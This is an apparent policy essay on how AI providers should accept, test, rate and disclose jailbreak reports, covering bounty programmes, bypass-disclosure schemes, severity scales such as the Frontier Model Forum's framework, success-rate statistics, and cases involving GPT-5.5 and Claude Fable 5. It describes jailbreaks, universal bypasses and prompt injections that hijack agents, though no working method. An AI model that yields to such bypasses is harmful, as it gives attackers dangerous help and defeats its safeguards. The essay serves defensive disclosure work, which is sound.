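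Google published criteria in October 2023 that excluded jailbreaks, as well as harmful answers already available online. It accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still listed Google DeepMind among the companies that exclude jailbreaks.

Microsoft has updated its AI terms more often than any other vendor in Piao and colleagues' sample, mostly to adjust rewards, and it has its own severity table for AI flaws. But Cattell and colleagues noted in 2024 that Microsoft excluded prompt injections unless they reached other users' privileged information. An ordinary jailbreak affects only the attacker's own session, so it would presumably have failed a similar test.

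0DIN, a bounty programme run by the browser maker Mozilla, takes reports on other companies' models. Its *Program Scope* lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others, but excludes some topics for some models. For example, 0DIN won't accept a jailbreak that gets Claude to discuss illicit substances.

The table compares the programmes that accept jailbreaks. The OpenAI confidentiality terms and the whole cyber row come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

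| Programme and date of terms | Which jailbreaks qualify | Who may take part | Pay | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological threats (March 2026) | New universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed answers | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, which covers even fixed jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, cyber (August 2026) | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No agreement to sign; finders coordinate publication with Anthropic |
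| OpenAI, private campaigns (March 2026) | Depends on the campaign; past ones covered biological risks | Accepted applicants | No amounts in the announcement | Non-disclosure agreement for the biological bounty, covering prompts, answers and findings |
| 0DIN (June 2026) | Guardrail bypasses on listed models, with some topics excluded | Not specified in the scope | $500 to $1,000 | Not specified in the scope |

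Anthropic's top reward is 35 times 0DIN's, but Anthropic also requires much more to earn it. 0DIN is most useful to someone who has found a weaker jailbreak, or one in a model whose maker won't accept the report. Before submitting, finders should ask 0DIN who will see their report and whether they may publish it themselves later.

The confidentiality terms for jailbreaks are stricter than those for ordinary flaws at the same companies. OpenAI asks people who report security bugs to stay quiet while it works on a fix, and then agrees a disclosure timeline with them. Anthropic's security policy supports a finder's right to publish, and asks anyone whose finding affects several AI services to report it to each of them. But participants in Anthropic's biological programme can't disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without permission.

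Some extra secrecy is justified because a jailbreak may keep working on other models long after one provider has blocked it. For the same reason, the other providers need to hear about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the prompts and harmful answers secret, but let finders tell governments and other affected companies, and describe their work in general terms after a fix. This seems a sensible compromise, and Anthropic's cyber programme already allows most of it.

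### A separate programme for bypasses

Providers can accept reports of jailbreaks without first settling whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute published a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, suggesting separate programmes for reports of safeguard bypasses. They call the paid version a Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme and the unpaid version a Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programme. Professional Security reports that the principles suggested in the post draw partly on the institute's experience of judging a contest in attacking AI agents.

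Under such a programme, the finder has to show that a safeguard failed. The NCSC's description of safeguards is broad enough to include protections against hijacked agents as well as refusal training and filters. A security team can therefore keep its narrow definition of a vulnerability and leave bypasses to people who understand the model's safeguards.

Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes the NCSC's view that open programmes bring in more varied submissions, while invite-only ones make risks easier to manage. The NCSC suggests a hybrid that anyone can join, with extra access for trusted testers. Parsons likes the idea, as might be expected from the chief operating officer of Intigriti, which sells bounty programmes. But he also raises a real trade-off. Few people have the necessary skills, which favours inviting known experts, but many researchers learn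 through public programmes.

Reports could also get worse treatment in a separate programme. Piao and colleagues found eight vendors that refused AI issues in their main programme and sent finders to a form or email address instead, and none of those channels offered a reward. OpenAI's practice of letting its safety and security teams pass reports between their two programmes is worth copying, because a finder who picks the wrong one doesn't have to start again.

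### Transluce's test

A provider that accepts bypasses still needs a threshold. Transluce, the non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a three-part test to decide which of its own findings to treat as security vulnerabilities. The problem must be reproducible, and:

- it must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable
- malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help
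- a specific technical fix must exist and be feasible

Transluce expects only a small minority of safeguard weaknesses to count as reportable vulnerabilities. These are mostly universal jailbreaks and weaknesses related to high-priority dangers such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. It calls most other problems with a model's behaviour, including flattery, manipulation and hate speech, "behavioural flaws", and decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing them.

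The first two parts would work well as an intake rule because they exclude the swearing chatbot without requiring proof that a specific person was hurt.

The third part is more of a problem. Suppose a finder has two universal jailbreaks that reveal the same weapons information. The provider can stop the first by updating a filter, but stopping the second would require a research breakthrough. On a strict reading, only the first is a security vulnerability, even though the second will stay dangerous for longer. OpenAI's case-by-case exception has the same effect because it requires discrete remediation steps.

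The rule makes some sense for Transluce, because a finder gains little by giving a developer time to fix a flaw the developer can't fix. Transluce can also withhold details that would mainly help attackers. But a provider deciding which reports to accept should leave out the rule's third part. The provider needs to know about jailbreaks it can't fix, because it could still watch for people using them, ban their accounts or restrict the model.

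### Three reports

The table applies the definitions and Transluce's test to three reports about a general-purpose chatbot.

| Report | CVE definition | Cattell and colleagues' "flaw" | Transluce's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rude answer | No | Only if the model card promises otherwise, and usually not from one example | Fails |
| A single prohibited answer | Probably not | Possibly, depending on the card and the harm | Usually fails |
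| A universal jailbreak in a dangerous domain | Arguable | Yes, if the card promises protection | Passes if a fix is feasible |

A jailbreak that only gets a model to be rude is easy to classify. OpenAI gives rude language as its example of an out-of-scope jailbreak, and a provider can send such reports to ordinary product feedback.

A jailbreak that produces a single prohibited answer is the hardest case to cover with a general rule. For example, a user might get a chatbot to explain one step in making an illegal drug when the same information is on the first page of a web search. OpenAI's public programme and Google's 2023 criteria would both exclude a report of this. 0DIN might pay for the report on some models but refuses drug-related jailbreaks on others. Cattell and colleagues expect models to make occasional mistakes, so they would normally want more than one example.

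Some incidents are unacceptable even once. If a single answer gives a correct and hard-to-find step in making a biological weapon, the provider should treat it as urgent, whether or not the method works on other questions. The provider should also keep a record of lesser cases, because ten people who each report one prohibited answer may all have found the same weakness without realising that it works more widely.

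A universal jailbreak should be reportable at any provider that claims to protect against the harm it enables. Anthropic would pay for one in biology if the finder had joined its programme. At OpenAI it might depend on whether a suitable campaign was open that month, but a dangerous finding shouldn't have to wait for one. Having someone at the provider read the report the same day matters much more than assigning the jailbreak a CVE.

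### What a company that uses someone else's model should accept

A travel company with a chatbot on its website probably didn't build the model and can't retrain it. Some companies respond by refusing all reports about their chatbots. Piao and colleagues found that the shopping site Skroutz put its chatbot out of scope. Taken literally, that rule would exclude a report that the chatbot was showing one customer another customer's orders. The travel site Priceline instead reviews AI issues case by case and pays when someone can exploit them "in a meaningful way".

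The CVE rules have a useful way of dividing responsibility between a product and its dependencies. If there was a secure way to use a dependency, each product that used it insecurely gets its own identifier. Otherwise, the products all share one.

Suppose a company's agent can issue refunds, and a customer tricks it into refunding an order that doesn't exist. The company could have made the agent check the order first, so the flaw is in its own product. If the customer gets the agent to explain how to build a weapon, and the same method works in every product that uses the model, the problem is mostly the model provider's. Under the CVE Program's rules, an organisation that issues CVE identifiers and learns of a flaw in something its own product depends on must notify the supplier if the supplier also issues them. A company that only uses a model can likewise notify the model's provider.

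Some jailbreaks matter more to the company than to the provider. A homework tutor for children shouldn't produce sexual stories, even if the provider permits them for adults. Cattell and colleagues let whoever deploys a system define what it is meant to do, so such a story would be a flaw in the tutor. The company should accept reports about any restriction it has added or advertised.

A company could put the following text in its policy, next to its rules for ordinary software flaws:

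> Our assistant runs on a model from another company. Please tell us if anyone can use the assistant to see another person's data or do something they are not authorised to do, or if text in a message, file or web page can make it act against its user. We also accept reports of ways around any restriction we have added or advertised. If you find a way to get dangerous help from the underlying model, please report it to the provider, whose contact details are below. If you cannot reach the provider, send us a short description without the prompts or answers, and we will contact them for you. We cannot give you permission to break the provider's rules on testing. Please use the feedback button for answers that are only rude or mistaken.

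The offer to contact the provider is useful because a paying customer may have an account manager there, while a stranger may get an automated reply. The company asks for a description without prompts or answers because its support staff probably can't store weapons instructions safely and aren't qualified to judge them.

The line about permission protects finders who might assume that a company's permission to test its product also covers the model underneath. The model provider's usage rules still apply, and a finder who breaks them could lose their account or face legal trouble. A company that wants outsiders to test for jailbreaks should therefore get the provider's agreement first.

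## How jailbreak reports are tested, rated and routed

A jailbreak may work on the first try, fail on the next four and then work again, whereas a reproducer for a memory bug usually either crashes the program every time or never does. Kumari's *Explained* relays Microsoft's warning that a prompt that fails once may get through when repeated or reworded.

The provider may also have changed the model or its filters since the finder's test. Anthropic says the classifiers that screen cyber requests to Claude Fable 5 may change in response to feedback. It can also adjust the "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. A jailbreak that worked on Monday might fail on Thursday because Anthropic widened that margin, even though the model is no safer.

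Someone then has to decide whether the answer is dangerous. A crash is obvious, but plausible attack code may not work. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, found that the leading models of the time usually complied with realistic requests for cyber help but were only moderately accurate. Models have improved a lot since then, so a triager can't assume the answer is nonsense. But a model may still comply without giving useful help, and it often takes a specialist to judge whether the help is useful.

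### What seven successes in ten trials mean

Suppose a finder says a jailbreak worked in 7 out of 10 trials. The true success rate could easily be well above or below 70%. The Wilson interval, a standard way of estimating the range from a small sample, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table shows how the interval narrows as n increases if the observed rate stays at 70%.

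| Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 7 in 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 14 in 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 21 in 30 | 52% to 83% |
| 35 in 50 | 56% to 81% |
| 70 in 100 | 60% to 78% |

The number of trials matters when a programme sets a minimum success rate. OpenAI, for example, requires prompt injections to work at least 50% of the time but doesn't say how many trials to run. An attack that succeeds in seven of ten trials could still have a true success rate of 45%. At the same observed rate, the finder would need about 30 trials before the whole confidence interval was above 50%.

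A failed reproduction is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the provider gets no successes in ten trials, the confidence interval for the jailbreak's success rate extends to 28%. A jailbreak that works one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so a triager who closes the report after ten failures will often be wrong.

Finders also need to say how many attempts their success rate covers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, uses one attempt in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, while a finder might use ten. A jailbreak that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. Both figures are accurate, but the second may be closer to what a patient attacker would experience, unless the provider bans the account after the first few failures.

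Selection can also inflate a reported success rate. Suppose a finder tries 100 phrasings ten times each, and each phrasing has a true success rate of 30%. There is roughly a 65% chance that at least one will succeed seven or more times by luck, and the finder may sincerely believe that this phrasing is special. The provider should therefore run new trials and ask how many other prompts the finder tried.

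A useful report of a jailbreak includes:

- the exact model version, and whether the finder used an app or the API
- the date and time of the trials, with request numbers if the service shows them
- the settings, including any system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools and control over randomness
- the number of trials and successes, and what the finder counted as a success
- whether each trial began in a new conversation

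The provider can use the times and request numbers to look up which filters were running, but only if it keeps the records. It should also keep old configurations for a while so that it can repeat the test on the system the finder used.

MLCommons (2026), an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, wants the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark to be written as code that others can audit and rerun. A script is just as useful in a disclosure report because it prevents disputes about what the finder typed.

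The provider needs to repeat the trials after a fix, and ten are rarely enough. Kumari describes a test of 10,000 jailbreak prompts in which Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. If a particular jailbreak still worked 4.4% of the time after a fix, there would be about a 64% chance that it failed in all ten new trials. With 100 trials, the chance that it failed in all of them would be about 1%.

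Testers should also try harmless requests, because a provider could stop nearly any jailbreak by blocking the whole subject. Resilient Cyber notes that security practitioners already complain that Fable 5's classifiers block legitimate defensive work. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 adversarial prompts written by experts, pairs each one with a benign prompt to detect unnecessary refusals.

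### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It rates only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, not those that help with biological weapons or other subjects. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

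The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity, and the other two measure how likely someone is to find and use the jailbreak.

| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to the model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
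| Ease of deployment | An expert must steer the model | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The final rating, from low to critical, comes from adding the severity and likelihood scores. The Forum treats capability gain as the most important component, and Tom's Hardware describes it as both a floor and a ceiling for the others.

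Some limit is necessary because simple addition could rank a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new above one that unlocks the model's full hacking ability. The first could score 0 for capability gain and 3 for each of the other three factors, for a total of 9. The second, if it is narrow and hard to use, might score 3 for capability gain and 1 for each of the others, for a total of 6.

Even when a jailbreak scores 0, the Forum expects the provider to deal with it under its ordinary policies and security ratings. For example, a jailbroken model might help someone flood a website with traffic, but criminals can already buy that service. The provider may still want to ban the user's account.

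Jailbreak ratings can go out of date too, because existing tools improve. Anthropic's draft framework, published in July 2026, gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been severe. Today every scanner can detect Log4Shell, so the same output would score zero for capability gain. A rating should therefore carry a date and name the tools the rater used for comparison.

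This is a sensible way to measure added danger, but it lets one company's weak safeguards lower the ratings of jailbreaks of other companies' models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that $24 was enough to develop a jailbreak that drew harmful cyber information from Grok 4.5. If attackers can cheaply get the same help from that model, a jailbreak of a better-defended model adds less danger. The other companies should still fix jailbreaks of their own models, because the company with weak safeguards may eventually improve them.

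### Rating an invented report

Suppose a finder reports a jailbreak that gets a hosted model to find flaws in websites and write working attacks against them. It succeeds in 35 of 50 new conversations. The provider's testers get a similar result, and two security specialists rate the jailbreak.

The specialists start with capability gain, comparing the attacks with what freely available models and scanners can produce. The jailbroken model saves a skilled attacker several days, but the same model without safeguards finds more serious flaws, so they rate the capability gain 2.

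The method works on many websites without changes, but not for writing malware or any other kind of attack. It scores a 2 for capability scope because it works on more than one target but not across two unrelated categories of attack.

The jailbreak scores 1 for ease of deployment because using it takes some skill. The user has to correct the model several times and recognise when it has strayed from the task, though a person with moderate experience could do this.

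The finder used an ordinary account and spent about $400, starting from ideas on public forums. The complete method isn't online. Ease of discovery gets a 2. The cost is useful evidence because raters who disagree about whether a jailbreak was easy to find can still agree on what it cost. For the two best-defended models in FAR.AI's test, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that an attacker would probably need more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

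The total is 7 out of 12, with 4 for severity and 3 for likelihood. Tom's Hardware doesn't give the cut-offs for the final rating, so calling this medium or high would be a guess. The component scores are more informative because they suggest what could change. If someone posts the method, ease of discovery rises to 3. If someone then packages it for beginners to run, ease of deployment also rises to 3, and the total becomes 10. But if a free model with no safeguards can soon write equally good attacks, capability gain falls to 0.

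The middle scores involve a lot of judgement. Another pair of specialists could reasonably give capability gain a 1 because much of the output needs correction. The provider should record the reason for each score, so that later readers can see whether people disagree about the facts or the scale.

### How Anthropic's draft differs

Anthropic's July draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, has four components very similar to the Forum's. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar, but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's. Anthropic adds up the component scores to get a level from 0 to 4, and intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is 0.

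The draft is clearer about what should count as capability gain. If a jailbreak produces many attacks and only a few work, an expert has to pick out the good ones, which lowers the score. The draft also separates hacking expertise from skill in using language models. A jailbreak might produce attacks that impress a professional hacker but itself require great skill with models to use.

In Anthropic's version, raters can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it because the model revealed a severe new flaw in widely used software, because no fix will be available soon, or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. This seems wise, since a formula with four components will miss some dangerous cases, and a provider has more reason to understate the severity of its own flaws than to overstate it.

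The draft's discoverability score could cause friction because it lowers a jailbreak's rating when the finder stays quiet. A jailbreak scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score if it is public. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate risk but a poor basis for payment. A bounty programme that uses such a scale should pay according to the jailbreak's severity, whether or not the finder published it.

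### Why CVSS and 0DIN give different answers

CVSS scores a flaw by how hard it is to exploit and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. A jailbreak that only produces instructions for a cyberattack harms none of these, so its base score would be zero.

CVSS also can't represent a success rate of 70% well, because it rates attack complexity only as low or high. And it doesn't account for whether the attacker could have got the same result elsewhere. It is still useful for flaws that a jailbroken model finds in other people's software, and for a prompt injection that makes an agent leak files.

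0DIN uses its own score from 0 to 10. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors affected, and BM is the share of models. RT is the share of subjects to which the method transfers, and FD is the average fidelity, meaning how fully the model gives the prohibited content. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 because it affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, transfers to two of three subjects and has a fidelity of 80%.

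The invented website jailbreak would score lower. It doesn't transfer to other subjects, so 0DIN's rules set RT to zero. If it affected one vendor in five and two models in ten, with a fidelity of 80%, it would score 3.2. Yet a method that made every model fully recite drug recipes and other prohibited material would score 10, even if anyone could find that material in a library.

0DIN's formula has no term for capability gain, so it indicates little about how much the answers would help an attacker. It is better at measuring how widely a jailbreak works, which helps in deciding which other companies to tell. The Forum's four components don't count affected vendors. A provider could sensibly use the Forum's scale to decide how urgently to respond and also record 0DIN's first two terms.

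0DIN's fidelity scores are also fairly easy to automate. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes modules that rate a model's output from 0 to 100 for subjects such as illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright violations. The scores measure how much prohibited content the model produced, but an expert may still have to check whether the content is correct.

### Which team should check the report

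OpenAI sends a report to its safety or security programme depending on the report's scope and which team owns the problem. Reports of flaws that give users access to data or features beyond their permissions go to the security programme, while reports of an attacker's text hijacking someone's agent and leaking their information go to the safety programme. The victim may lose the same data in both cases, but different engineers probably have to fix the problem.

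To handle a jailbreak report, someone has to run the trials, a specialist has to judge the answers, and an engineer who understands the safeguards has to work out whether a fix is possible. Few people can do all three. One person should stay responsible for the report until it is closed, or the finder may get three partial replies and no decision.

The subject of a report determines which specialist should check it. A security engineer can judge whether an exploit works, often by running it in an isolated system. Nobody should test instructions for a biological weapon by following them, so a biologist has to compare the model's answer with what is already known and consider which missing steps would still stop an amateur. A small provider may not employ such specialists and should arrange outside help before it needs it.

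Language models can mark answers so that specialists don't have to read every one. Scale AI gives each adversarial question its own marking rubric and has a panel of language models apply it. A provider could ask a biologist to write the rubric and check a sample of the answers that the models marked. A rubric can miss a dangerous answer that its writer didn't anticipate, so the sample should include some answers that the models marked as harmless.

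### Handling reports that contain dangerous text

A good jailbreak report may itself be hazardous because it could contain a working method, a detailed answer about a weapon, or both. Ordinary ticket systems are bad at keeping this material private. They email the full text to a list of people, keep it in backups and sometimes show it to contractors.

The safest approach is to ask for the report in two parts. The first should give the subject, the model, the number of trials and a general description of the harm. The provider can then decide who needs to see the rest and give the finder a secure place to upload it. The provider should reply quickly, because a finder who hears nothing for weeks has to keep the dangerous material in the meantime.

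The people who run the trials need the prompts and the specialist needs the answers, but neither necessarily needs both. Keeping the two in separate files limits what a single leak can reveal. Staff also shouldn't paste either into an outside chatbot to get a summary.

Keeping prompts secret also keeps the test reliable. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that they stay out of training data. If the prompts in a jailbreak report end up in training data, the next model may refuse those exact prompts but remain vulnerable to slightly different ones, and the provider would wrongly believe it had fixed the weakness.

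Some finders will send everything in the first email anyway. The provider should move the material to restricted storage and continue triage, since rejecting the report would discourage the finder from reporting again. It should also tell finders when they can delete their own copies. Finders may need to keep some evidence in case of a dispute, but a redacted version with the trial counts is often enough.

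### What a company that uses the model can fix

When a company whose product runs on someone else's model receives a jailbreak report, it first has to find out whether the problem is in the model or in its own product. It can try the same method on the model without the product's instructions, data and tools. If the method still works, the model's provider needs to know. The company should use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous request where possible, and it must still follow the provider's rules on testing.

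But the company is still responsible for fixing its own product when the weakness is in the model. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises companies to assume someone will manipulate the model and to limit what it can then do. Microsoft also says the company should judge severity by the consequences, such as unauthorised access or an automated action, more than by the technique used.

| What the report shows | What the company should fix | What to send the provider |
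|---|---|---|
| An assistant shows staff salary records they have no right to see | Limit it to files that the user may open | The bypass method, if it also works outside the product |
| An agent can be talked into deleting customer records | Require a person's approval for deletions | Usually nothing |
| The assistant writes malware | Filter its output and watch for repeated attempts | The full report, through a secure channel |
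| A user gets around a topic restriction the company added | Change its own instructions or filters | Nothing, unless the provider supplied the restriction |

The first row is typical of flaws that people blame on jailbreaks. The assistant could reveal the salaries only because someone had given it access to them. A new safeguard from the provider might block the reported wording, but another wording could still expose the same files.

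The company should add its settings to any report it passes on to the model provider. The finder sees only the finished product and may not know which model it uses, what the system prompt says or which filters the company has turned off. Without those details, the provider may be unable to reproduce the jailbreak and may close the report. The company should also repeat the test whenever it switches to a new model version, because its old instructions may no longer work the same way.

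### Who settles a dispute over severity

A finder and a provider may agree on how many jailbreak attempts succeeded and still disagree about the rating. Payment often depends on the rating, and the speed of the response may too.

Most disputes will probably be about capability gain. A jailbreak earns the Forum's top score only if the jailbroken model performs about as well as the same model without safeguards. Usually only the provider has that version, so the finder can't check the comparison and has to trust the provider's answer.

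Barton-Cooper and Gleave trace the US government's suspension of access to Claude Fable 5 to an alleged narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argues that a shared scale for rating jailbreaks would let developers and governments discuss such risks in consistent terms. It would help, but the two sides could still give the same jailbreak different scores.

An outside arbiter could compare the jailbroken model with the unrestricted one and publish a rating without revealing the jailbreak. The arbiter would need specialists, secure storage and access to the provider's systems. Government testing institutes are the most obvious candidates because they already have some of these. But a finder might hesitate to send a jailbreak to a body with links to intelligence agencies.

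Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers. FINRA is a promising model for settling disputes over jailbreaks because it runs an arbitration service for investors and brokers. However, a government agency oversees FINRA, and neither article says that the new body would handle jailbreak disputes. Finders would have good reason to doubt an arbiter that the companies had set up and could overrule.

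The drawbacks of arbitration are that more people would see the dangerous material and the few available specialists would have less time for fixes. It makes sense to reserve it for disagreements that change what happens next, such as whether the provider treats the jailbreak as urgent. The provider should work to the higher rating until the arbiter decides, because rushing a fix that turns out to be less urgent wastes some engineering time, while a delay could leave a dangerous method working for weeks.

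## When to disclose a model flaw that affects every API consumer

After PHP's maintainers released their fix, everyone who ran PHP still had to install it. The provider of a hosted model can change the model or its filters once for all later requests, so API consumers, whose products call the model, have nothing to install. Attackers also have no patch to study. They may notice that a method has stopped working, but they learn much less from that than they would from a corrected line of code.

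When one provider serves one version of a model from its own servers and the fix is complete, the patch gap largely disappears, and with it the main reason for keeping details secret after a fix. But often the fix is only partial, or some customers stay on older versions or reach the model through a cloud reseller. The same attack may also work on rival companies' models, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

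API consumers and the public can use a notice that a safeguard has failed, on which subjects and in which models. Only the providers and a few testers need the method for bypassing it, which is the dangerous part. A timetable can therefore set one date for the public notice and a later date, or none, for publishing the method.

### What counts as a fix

The disclosure clock should start when a testable report arrives at the provider's published address. If it started when the provider acknowledged the report, the provider could delay it by not replying. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a provider might do this because a written record of a known risk could later help someone who sues the company. Gleave's organisation has good contacts at the big AI companies, but he says they still decide alone when to update their safeguards.

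The countdown to disclosure should stop when somebody has checked that the fix works everywhere the provider is responsible for. If that hasn't happened by the deadline, the public notice should still go out then.

| Where the flaw is | What a fix is | When the clock starts | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted model | The method and its obvious variants fail in new trials, to a standard agreed at the start | When the provider receives a testable report | When the finder or another outsider confirms the result |
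| A hosted model with a partial mitigation | The same; the mitigation only buys time | On the original date | It keeps running |
| Older versions of the model | A filter that covers them, or their withdrawal | On the original date | When no unprotected version is left |
| Copies served by a cloud reseller | The provider's update, running on the reseller's platform | On the original date | When each reseller confirms the update |
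| Rival companies' models | Each company's own tested fix | When each company receives the report | On one common date, even if a company has not finished |
| Open-weight models | A safer release, plus filters at the companies that host the model | When the developer and main hosts receive the report | For the notice, after a short fixed period; for the method, possibly never |

Partial fixes are probably the most common case. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it reproduces a reported jailbreak, mitigates it and then tests again. When retesting, a tester needs about 300 failed attempts in a row to show with 95% confidence that the jailbreak now works less than 1% of the time.

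A provider that calls a flaw "fixed" should publish how often the attack still works and how many more harmless requests the fix blocks. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If one attempt in a hundred still got through, somebody who made 70 attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, so the remaining danger is probably lower than those odds suggest. The new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

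Older versions need separate tests. A filter in front of several models can protect all of them, but retraining the newest model does not protect customers still using the previous one. The provider should also try the same requests on weaker models without any jailbreak. When Anthropic did this for the Amazon report, every model it tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, and an embargo would have protected very little.

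A provider that sells through resellers loses some control over when a fix reaches every customer. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it promised access on its own platforms on 1 July, but on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds only as quickly as possible. That delay involved restoring a service, and a security filter might reach resellers faster. Still, a provider shouldn't announce that everyone has a fix until each reseller has confirmed it.

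Open-weight models are the hardest case. The developer can release a safer version, and companies that host the model can add filters, but neither fixes the copies already on people's own machines. *Policy Pulse* adds that disclosure guidance has to account for fine-tuned versions that nobody controls.

Keeping a jailbreak for an open-weight model secret gives limited protection, because a person who has the model's files can often train the refusals away instead. The method is worth hiding mainly when it also works on hosted models or on public chat services that run the open-weight model. Transluce applies its exception for dangerous details especially to models that nobody can patch.

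### What the public learned about GPT-5.5

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 while testing the model before launch, so OpenAI heard about it first, before any API consumer was exposed. This is the best time to find such a flaw because the provider can still postpone the release.

OpenAI says in the model's system card, which describes its safety tests, that it then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave AISI to recheck had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI also reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from other outside testers' campaigns. This is encouraging, but it does not replace retesting AISI's jailbreak.

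OpenAI made the finding public in April 2026 in the system card, which it updated on 24 April to describe the safeguards for API access (OpenAI, 2026). AISI published its own evaluation on 30 April, according to *Policy Pulse*. OpenAI's account gives the scope of the jailbreak and how long it took to develop, but not the method.

OpenAI was right to publish this much. A customer who read the card could learn that experts had broken the safeguards with an afternoon's work and that nobody outside the company had confirmed the repair. But the passage about the jailbreak gives API consumers no instructions, and it doesn't mention any earlier warning to them or to rival developers. OpenAI may have told other large developers in confidence through an industry body, but outsiders couldn't know that.

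When a tester finds a flaw before launch, the natural deadline is launch day. If the tester can't confirm the fix by then, the provider should delay the release or restrict the affected requests until a retest is possible. The provider should also announce when the retest is done, because customers who read only the first announcement won't know whether the flaw has been fixed.

### A report that went to the government

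The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 resulted from a reported bypass. Anthropic confirms that the government acted after learning of the Amazon report. Both products use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards for general use, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted defenders.

Anthropic released the models on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday evening Amazon called US administration officials to share its findings, and at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Miami Herald (2026) instead says that Amazon's engineers gave their report to the Commerce Department on Friday.

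The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and also lacked specifics. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

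The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. API consumers lost the service on the day of the order, with no time to prepare. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so products that could switch to one could keep running.

It isn't clear when Anthropic first heard of the bypass. Axios doesn't say whether Amazon contacted the company before calling the government. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of dismissing the finding as isolated when it could have fixed the bypass or paused access. This suggests Anthropic had some chance to act, though perhaps only during Friday's calls.

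Anthropic maintains that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security and a respected specialist in vulnerability disclosure, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. However, Anthropic had chosen to show her the report. The remedy also suggests that a quieter process might have worked. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes it as a single filter aimed at one technique, which ended an 18-day standoff after the Commerce Department's testing centre had reviewed the safeguards.

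A finder may have good reason to go to the government, for example if the provider has ignored a report of a dangerous flaw. But only the provider can switch on a new filter within hours, so the finder should tell the provider no later than anyone else. The government also needs a stated threshold for acting. *Policy Pulse* objects that this recall had no published technical threshold and no appeal process that outsiders could see.

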